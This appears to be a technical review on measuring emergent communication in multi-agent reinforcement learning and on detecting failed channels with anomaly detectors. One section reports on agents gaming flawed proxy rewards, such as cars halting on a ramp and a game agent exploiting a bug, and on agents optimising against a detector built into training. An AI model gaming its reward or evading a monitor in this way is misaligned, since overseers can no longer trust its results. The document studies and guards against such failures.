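Recording messages and actions is easier than intervening, but the records can suggest communication where there is none and miss it where it exists. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, taken over many episodes. Suppose an agent always announces its next move truthfully and its partner always makes the best reply. If the payoffs vary randomly between rounds, the best reply to "action 1" is action 1 in half of the rounds and action 2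 in the other half. The measure is then zero on average, although the partner listens perfectly.

The opposite error occurs when both agents respond to the same thing. If the receiver in the two-state game can see the state for itself, its act will match an accurate message every time. Instantaneous coordination is 1 bit, but changing the message would not change the act.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. Their agents were four predators that had to catch prey in pairs. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with the size of the channel, but messages might predict actions even if agents ignored them, because predators chasing the same prey might act alike. More convincing evidence is that when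 predators could not see their teammates, teams trained with a channel earned much more reward than teams trained without one.

### Five cases in the two-state game

The table compares the main measures. Entropy, information and influence are in bits, and influence is calculated as if every message were equally likely. The last column gives the reward lost when the receiver gets messages from other episodes instead of the current one.

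| Case | Sender (p, q) | Receiver (x, y) | Message rate | Entropy | Information | Influence | Reward J | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Babbling | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Informative messages, ignored | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Working code | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Receiver obeys noise | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

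The message rate only distinguishes silence from the other cases. Information and influence together identify the working code in this table, but they can fail in other cases. If the sender uses message 1 for state 1 and the receiver takes it to mean state 2, both measures are 1 bit, and only the reward, which is zero, shows the mismatch.

### Taking the channel away

The obvious way to test the value of a channel is to remove it and see how much reward the agents lose. Researchers can replace every message with a blank after training, shuffle messages between episodes, or train new agents without a channel, and these methods can give very different results.

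The 80:20 game shows why the method matters. Suppose a babbling sender uses two words at random and its receiver always takes act 1, for a reward of 0.8. The receiver has never encountered a blank, so its network might respond by choosing each act half the time. Suppose the receiver of a working code would respond to a blank in the same way.

| Pair | Real messages | Blanks after training | Shuffled messages | New agents without a channel |
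|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Working code | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Blanking the channel makes the babbling pair lose 0.3, even though its messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues warn about this effect because neural networks are very sensitive to inputs unlike those they were trained on. Shuffling the messages avoids most of the problem because the receiver still gets familiar messages at their usual frequencies.

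Agents with the working code score 0.5 lower when their messages are replaced with blanks and 0.32 lower when the messages are shuffled, but new agents trained without a channel score only 0.2 lower. The new agents have had time to learn the best policy without messages, while the receiver in the original pair still relies on a code that no longer works. Shuffling therefore shows how much trained agents depend on their messages, and retraining shows how much better agents can do with a channel than without one. Lowe and colleagues recommend retraining for comparing methods.

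Retraining agents without a channel can also show no difference in reward even when agents with a channel do communicate. The retrained agents may find a convention that earns just as much, as the players did in Battle of the Sexes.

A recent test of acting without messages falls between these methods. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained agents that each controlled some of the joints of one simulated robot. The agents learned mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the task, where they could always exchange messages. In one version, they could not exchange messages when acting in the real task. The robots earned reward for moving and incurred a cost for exceeding a speed limit, and the researchers capped that cost either loosely or tightly. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over three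 runs.

| Robot | Loose limit, messages | Loose limit, none | Tight limit, messages | Tight limit, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1303 | 1974 ± 506 | 1166 ± 513 |
| Ant, two agents | 1836 ± 678 | 1491 ± 80 | 2268 ± 134 | 1192 ± 445 |
| Ant, four agents | 1574 ± 304 | 1657 ± 162 | 1241 ± 566 | 1032 ± 57 |

HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, lost the most reward without messages under the loose limit. Its runs without messages varied so much that chance could explain the loss, though it also lost reward under the tight limit. The results for Ant, which has four legs, were inconsistent. Four agents lost nothing under the loose limit, while two agents lost almost half their reward under the tight one. But the two agents had a cost of 24.3 with messages and 0.9 without them, against a limit of 0.2, so some of their extra reward with messages may have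 come from speeding.

Even a reliable fall in reward would be hard to interpret. In these agents, messages help update each agent's memory at every step, so removing them gives the policy different memories from those it trained on. In HalfCheetah, the agents may have lost useful information, or the policy may have failed because its inputs were unfamiliar. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they did not train a world model without messages, which would help separate these explanations. The four-agent Ant result under the loose limit is easier to interpret, because a policy that does as well without messages evidently doesn't need them.

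### Partners from other training runs

The most demanding test pairs a sender from one seed with a receiver from another. With K seeds, the average reward in these mixed pairs is

J_cross = [1 / (K(K−1))] Σ J(sender i, receiver j), summed over all i ≠ j.

Agents that succeed with unfamiliar partners share a code that doesn't depend on having trained together, but agents that fail may still communicate with their original partners. Suppose that ten pairs solve the two-state game and five end up with each of the two possible codes. Each sender then shares its code with four of the nine unfamiliar receivers, so J_cross is 0.44, although every original pair scores 1. Chauhan and Bera's drones and vehicles likewise succeeded with their own partners but rarely with others.

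A small difference between original and mixed pairs can also be misleading. In the 80:20 game, silent pairs that always take act 1 earn 0.8 with any partner. They look perfectly compatible because they never communicate. Mixed pairs are therefore informative only if their reward exceeds what agents can earn without a channel.

### When fewer messages mean a better code

The message rate can fall because agents are learning to communicate more efficiently, which can be mistaken for the start of a collapse. In the fire example, a sender that stops reporting "no fire" cuts its message rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent but still conveys 0.08 bits per episode. The number-sharing teams also settled on an efficient routine of one broadcast per agent.

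Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a larger example. Three predators searched a grid for stationary prey and sent messages over a simulated radio channel where transmissions could interfere with each other. The agents learned when to transmit, and their transmission probability settled at about 0.65. Their final performance was about as good as that of agents that transmitted at every step, with roughly 35 per cent fewer transmissions. They sent most often at the start of an episode and around when one of them found the prey. An alarm based on the message rate alone could have falsely indicated a failing channel.

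The researchers also looked for signalling and listening. To test signalling, they compared ten messages from agents that had just seen the prey with ten from episodes where no agent saw it. Their measure was cosine similarity,

cos(m, m′) = m · m′ / (‖m‖ ‖m′‖),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The messages about seeing the prey resembled one another significantly more than the other messages did. Hu and Krishnamachari use the name "speaker consistency" for this, but their values are not comparable with the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues report. The statistical test may also overstate the certainty of the result, because ten messages produce 45 pairs that are not independent.

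Listening was measured by how much communication raised reward. For the predators, the gain was 1.44, from −2.55 to −1.11. This suggests that the channel was useful, but doesn't show which messages changed which actions. In one episode, a predator that could not see the prey turned towards it immediately after a teammate found the prey and sent a message. Replaying that moment with a different message would have shown whether the message caused the turn.

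### When a channel comes to life late

Researchers can also mistake a pair that is slowly learning to communicate for one that has failed to learn. In the two-state game, the reward stays almost flat while a pair escapes from babbling, and the other measures also barely change. When p−q and x−y have reached 0.1, halfway through the escape described earlier, information and influence are still only 0.007 bits each, which would look flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 1 bit.

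The measures rise so late because the information conveyed is approximately (p−q)²/(2 ln 2) bits when p−q is small. If p−q is 0.1, a tenth of its maximum, the sender's messages convey less than a hundredth of a bit. Plotting p−q and x−y directly, or information on a logarithmic scale, would show the growth much earlier.

Detecting such small differences from recorded messages takes a lot of data. With 200 episodes of each state, a difference of 0.1 between p and q is about twice its standard error. A difference of 0.01 needs about 20,000 episodes of each state to reach the same ratio. A researcher with access to the networks can avoid this sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly. Even then, a difference near zero describes only the current policy, as the slow channel in Chauhan and Bera's experiments shows. To judge whether a channel is dead, researchers therefore need to track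 p−q and x−y over time and keep training as long as both are growing together.

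## Anomaly detection for failures in trained agents

Swapping messages between episodes and retraining agents without a channel take time, so a researcher with hundreds of trained agents may want a faster way to decide which ones to examine. An anomaly detector can help by scoring behaviour by its distance from a reference taken as normal and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The researcher needs examples of normal behaviour but no description of the failure. Choosing those examples is much of the difficulty with silent agents, because if they come from an agent that has never sent a message, its silence will count as normal.

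### Inputs, episodes and policies

An input-level detector compares an agent's observation at one step with its earlier observations. An episode-level detector compares a stretch of the agent's behaviour, or the reward it earned, with the same agent's past record. A policy-level detector compares the whole agent with other agents.

In the example of the one-in-a-hundred fire, suppose the sender has been silent since training began. An input-level detector may raise an alarm because fires are rare, but it would do the same if the sender reported every fire. An episode-level detector finds about ten failures in a thousand episodes, the same as in the previous thousand. Only a comparison with an agent that reports fires shows that those failures were avoidable.

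The agent's own record is more useful when a working agent breaks. If the sender had reported every fire and then stopped, its failures would rise from none to about ten in a thousand episodes. But it would take about 300 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fire.

### Unusual inputs

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for unusual inputs inside the policy network. Their detector reads f(s), the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers group these lists by the action the agent chose, and calculate a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c for each action c. A new state s then gets the score

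M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c).

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the numbers normally vary little. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the threshold comes from a standard statistical table. For 50 numbers and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is about 67.5. A more robust version estimates the means and covariances from the most tightly clustered part of the data, so that stray examples distort them less.

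The researchers tested the detector on agents playing six Atari games. Half of the test states were abnormal, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The robust version correctly classified 90.8 to 99.3 per cent of states when the abnormal ones contained small changes designed to mislead the agent. Its accuracy varied much more when the abnormal states were images from a different game. It scored 97.4 per cent when Asterix images appeared in Space Invaders, but 46.4 per cent when Space Invaders images appeared in Asterix.

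Such a detector might hinder a pair that is learning to communicate. If a sender has always been silent, its first real message is an unusual input for the receiver. One version of the method, meant for use during training, discards a whole run of play if half of its states look abnormal. In a communication game, that rule could remove the examples the receiver needs to learn from. This is a guess, because the Atari agents had no partners.

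Robots can run similar checks on camera images. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, trained a robot arm to reach for a door handle and collected 3,700 images of normal behaviour. Their detector finds the stored image that most resembles the current one, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. On 467 new images, 96 of them abnormal, it caught 79 of the abnormal ones (82.3 per cent) and raised 28 false alarms, so 73.8 per cent of its alarms were correct. It missed at least one collision with the handle.

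After an alarm, the robot arm first paused. If that didn't help, it moved slightly at random, and if that also failed, it restarted from a position likely to work. In 20 trials with disturbances such as a hand blocking the view, the arm succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent without detection and recovery. On a second task, in which a pretrained policy had to put an object in a bowl, recovery raised success from 48 to 60 per cent, a gain of three trials out of 25.

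That second policy succeeded only 56 per cent of the time when nobody disturbed it, and it often failed because it released the object too early. The researchers attribute the failures that remained after recovery to the policy itself. A habitual mistake like this resembles habitual silence, because restoring the agent's normal behaviour also restores the mistake.

### Unusual episodes

To check an agent against its own past, a detector needs some memory of that past, and a full log can be too large for a small device. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the log with a learned expectation. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Their method estimates what should already have happened, such as how much battery a small drone has used since its last charge.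 The drone keeps a running total,

Ḡ_t = R_t + γ(S_{t−1}) Ḡ_{t−1},

where R_t is the battery used in the latest step. The factor γ is 0 at the charging station and 1 everywhere else, so the total starts again after each charge. From experience, the method learns which totals are likely at each location. It raises the estimated probability of an anomaly when the actual total falls outside the likely range.

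In the test, the drone moved between four locations, using 2 per cent of its battery for a clockwise move and 1 per cent for an anticlockwise one. It was supposed to move clockwise a tenth of the time, averaging about 1.1 per cent per step. After 10,000 steps, the researchers made it move clockwise nine tenths of the time, raising the average to about 1.9 per cent. The estimated probability of an anomaly rose, as it did when they simulated a faulty engine instead. They acknowledge that simple rules would do better on their test tasks. The method's advantage is that its memory use doesn't grow with time.

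A sender could keep a similar total of the messages it has sent since the last fire. But if the expected total came from a silent sender, it would be zero, and the actual total would match it.

### Policies that serve the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed the task of detecting abnormal policies. They studied agents trained on a proxy reward, a convenient stand-in for the true reward that the designer cares about. In their four simulated environments, agents controlled some of the cars on a road, set social distancing levels during a COVID-19 epidemic, chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid.

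For these tasks the researchers wrote nine flawed proxies. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one measured speed on only part of the road. They then trained networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and under four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

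One abrupt change produced a passive agent. In a task where cars joined a highway from a ramp, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed then rose because the highway cars, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake. Average journey time also rose because the ramp cars were stuck. Like the ground vehicle that learned to stand still without messages, these cars stayed put, but they did so because the proxy rewarded stopping more than merging.

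In the epidemic task, the proxy ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals saw many signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. This time the change was not abrupt. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. This generally agreed with the game score, but some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level.

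Most of the flawed proxies would have looked reasonable beforehand, because they had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even for policies that did badly on it. The trend among smaller networks also gave little warning of the abrupt changes, so Pan and colleagues turned to anomaly detection.

### Measuring distance from a trusted policy

The Polynomaly benchmark has five subtasks with 74 policies in total, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled each policy by its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The detector gets a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized network that people have checked and found acceptable, but it doesn't see the true reward.

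The unknown policy acts in the simulation, and at regular intervals the detector calculates what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. If P and Q are the two policies' action probabilities, one measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

H(P,Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)².

The distance between the policies is 0 if they agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can be used instead. The detector's final score is either the mean of these distances over the run or the difference between the largest and the smallest.

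The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. This is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, and guessing would give 50.

| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, speed near the ramp only | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
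| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task. The mean distance was nearly useless for the cars that stopped on the ramp, and its Jensen-Shannon version did worse than guessing on the epidemic task. The range did best on the epidemic task, perhaps because the larger policy differed from the trusted one mainly when it tightened restrictions early. A user who didn't already know the failure would have had no obvious way to choose the right measure.

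The samples are also small. The merging subtask with wrong weights has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing the ranking of one pair changes the AUROC by 4.8 points.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of problematic policies caught):

F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

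The reported F-1 scores are from whichever threshold makes them highest, and someone without labels couldn't choose that threshold. In the merging subtask with wrong weights, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as a detector that flagged every policy. Seven of the ten policies there are problematic, so flagging them all would give a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. The range detector's scores of 0.720 near the ramp and 0.857 at the bottleneck are also what flagging every policy would give.

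### When a different code looks worse than silence

None of Pan and colleagues' tasks has a message channel. In a communication game, distance from a trusted policy has another problem, because the agents can choose their symbols freely. If the trusted sender in the two-state game uses message 1 in state 1 and message 2 in state 2, four other senders would score as follows on the Hellinger distance.

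| Unknown sender | p, q | Distance in state 1 | Distance in state 2 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite code | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Silence | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Babbling | ½, ½ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The opposite code is the most abnormal of the four by mean distance, although it works perfectly with a receiver that learned it. Silence comes second, and babbling looks fairly normal. The range identifies silence but gives babbling the same score as the two working codes. A detector for communication failures therefore needs inputs that don't change when the symbols are swapped, such as the information in the messages, their influence on the receiver and the reward.

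### Choosing a reference

Other references have different blind spots.

| Reference | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Departures from behaviour that people have checked | A different code or a better policy also looks abnormal |
| Earlier checkpoint | Loss of a code that the agent once used | An agent that was always silent matches it |
| Other seeds | A failure that most runs avoid | If most runs fail, the successes look abnormal |
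| Scripted player | Reward that good messages would earn | Someone has to write it for each task |
| Agents trained without a channel | Whether the channel has added any reward | Equal rewards are harmless if the task needs no messages |

Comparing an agent with an earlier saved copy of itself, called a checkpoint, would have helped to detect the reasoner that went idle during training on mathematics problems and the Among Us crewmates that went back to voting at random. However, if networks start without a language, the messages from an early checkpoint are meaningless. A detector that used this checkpoint as its baseline would flag agents that learned to communicate and miss those that never did.

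Runs trained with other random seeds are a good reference only when most of them succeed. In Treasure Hunt, most of the ordinary runs failed, so a detector that treated the majority as normal would flag the successful ones. When runs split into two clusters, as the robot arm runs did, their average doesn't represent either cluster.

A scripted player and agents trained without a channel are most useful together. The difference between their rewards shows how much messages could add, and a learned pair can be judged by the share of that difference it gains. By this measure, the learned sender in Chauhan and Bera's experiments achieved about 15 per cent of the possible gain with the robot arms and about 98 per cent with the drone and the ground vehicle. The measure is meaningless for the two humanoids, which had almost nothing to gain from messages. The comparison needs no trusted code, and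 it distinguishes a failed channel from one the task never required.

### Giving every agent the same test

Passive observation may never produce the situation in which a fault matters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection*, therefore train a probe, a policy whose inputs make abnormal systems easier to recognise. Their method, InterSAD, applies the probe to many systems and condenses each system's response into a list of numbers, uᵢ. It then adjusts the probe to reduce

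Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖,

where ū is the average list. Because most of the systems are normal, training favours inputs to which normal systems respond alike, and a faulty system then stands out.

The researchers tested InterSAD on 1,000 simulated robots of each of three types, a tenth of which had slightly different limbs. In the faulty HalfCheetah robots, the limb parts were 50 mm across instead of 46 mm. After ten steps of interaction, InterSAD reached an AUROC of 93.0 per cent for HalfCheetah and 99.9 per cent for the other two types. The best detector that used random inputs reached between 76.7 and 82.4 per cent. In another test, 1 per cent of 10,000 simulated shoppers gave false responses to 0.5 per cent of the items they saw. InterSAD reached 99.75 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the best detector that used random recommendations.

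A researcher could similarly test receivers by sending each one the same messages in the same situations, but InterSAD would need changes. Receivers with opposite codes give opposite responses to the same message, and if most receivers ignored their messages, one that responded to them would look faulty. A probe designed to elicit similar responses might even select situations where messages make no difference.

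### Detectors for teams

Teams give a detector something else to compare, since agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same reward. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents trained by Q-learning. Their method, DisQ, takes each agent's estimated reward for its best available action and adds up the differences over every pair of agents,

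D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|,

and selects a starting state for testing if D exceeds a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold is the value that D exceeds in about 10 per cent of ordinary starting states. DisQ makes this choice before the episode begins, which saves the cost of running unpromising tests.

One test game has a speaker that cannot move and a listener that has to reach the correct landmark. With separately trained agents, DisQ combined with a genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, or 23 per cent. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000, or 5 per cent. DisQ also did better than random testing in most, but not all, of the other configurations. DisQ cannot detect a disagreement that develops only later in an episode.

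These failures are defined relative to the policy being tested. An episode counts as a failure if its reward is at or below the 5th percentile in random testing, so a permanently silent pair would have about the same baseline failure rate as a pair with an excellent code. DisQ's threshold also comes from the policy being tested. In the 80:20 game, suppose that a silent sender's partner always takes act 1. The receiver's expected reward is 0.8 in every episode. The sender sees the state, so its expected reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The difference is 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, where the pair fails. Because state 2 occurs in a fifth of episodes, the threshold is also 0.8 and, apart from estimation errors, no state exceeds it. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would detect every failure.

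Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, try to identify which agent in a team failed first. They calculate J = −log π(a*|o), where a* is the action that an agent currently prefers after observation o. They then change the observation slightly, by η, and measure how far J departs from a straight-line prediction:

J(o + η) − J(o) − ∇J(o)·η.

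A large departure suggests that a small change in what the agent sees could sharply alter its decision. The method treats the first agent to depart unusually far, compared with fault-free runs, as the suspected source. An agent may look unstable only because a teammate has disturbed it, so a second stage uses the critic, which estimates future reward, to trace the disturbance back. Over 500 episodes of a navigation game and 100 of StarCraft II, the method identified the original source between 88.2 and 99.4 per cent of the time.

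The method assumes that each failure starts with one agent, which fits an attack or a broken sensor. Babbling does not start with one agent, because neither agent could improve the outcome alone. Silence is even harder for the method to detect. A sender that chooses the blank with certainty, whatever it observes, has J = 0 everywhere, so it appears perfectly stable.

### How often an alarm is right

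Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 policies have collapsed, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of collapsed policies but flags 10 per cent of working ones. It flags 45 of the 50 collapsed policies and 95 of the 950 working ones, so about 32 per cent of its 140 alarms are correct. For 90 per cent of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

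This problem is often hard to see in test sets because they contain so many failures. About half of the policies in Polynomaly are problematic, and at that proportion 90 per cent of the same invented detector's alarms would be correct. The door-handle detector raised false alarms on about 7.5 per cent of normal images. A fifth of its test images were abnormal, and 73.8 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only 1 per cent of the images had been abnormal, about 10 per cent of its alarms would have been correct.

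The rate of collapse also varies greatly between communication games. When most runs fail, as in Treasure Hunt, it would be simpler to test every run than to use an alarm to choose which ones to inspect.

### A cheap alarm followed by a test of the channel

Where collapse is less common, a researcher could combine the two kinds of check as follows.

1. Compare a scripted sender with agents trained without a channel. If the script earns no more, silence is not a failure in this task and the check can stop.
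2. Calculate each trained pair's reward and the information its messages carry about what the sender observed. Flag a pair if its reward is no higher than that of agents without a channel, or if its messages carry no more information than shuffled ones. Don't flag a pair just for sending few messages.
3. In each flagged pair, replace the receiver's messages with messages from other episodes, and record whether its actions change and how much reward the pair loses.
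4. Apply the same test to a random sample of the pairs that raised no alarm.
5. If a pair fails, keep its sender fixed and train a new receiver, then keep its receiver fixed and train a new sender.

Testing the channel directly removes most of the false alarms. Suppose the replacement test correctly identifies 95 per cent of collapsed pairs, mislabels 2 per cent of working ones as collapsed, and makes its errors independently of the detector. Of the 140 flagged policies, it would label about 43 collapsed ones and 2 working ones as collapsed, so about 96 per cent of those labels would be right.

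The smaller the loss, the more episodes the test needs. In the 80:20 game, a hundred episodes would clearly show the loss from shuffling the messages of a working code. If a partial code raised the reward only from 0.80 to 0.85, the test would need about 900 episodes with the original messages and 900 with shuffled ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

The random sample gives only a rough idea of what the alarm has missed. In the example, 5 collapsed policies remain among the 860 that raised no alarm, so a sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 46 per cent of the time.

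The last step shows whether the sender, the receiver or both are failing. If a new receiver raises the reward, the old sender's messages were informative and the old receiver ignored or misread them. If a new sender raises it, the old receiver was already responding to messages. If neither replacement helps, even though each new agent can learn its part with a competent partner, the original pair is probably babbling or silent on both sides, and both agents need to change together.

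Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could also add a detector to the training objective, so that agents learn to avoid abnormal behaviour. They warn that the agents would then be optimising against the detector. If training rewards a high score on the alarm in step 2, a good score is no longer reliable evidence that the agents are communicating, and every pair needs the replacement test.
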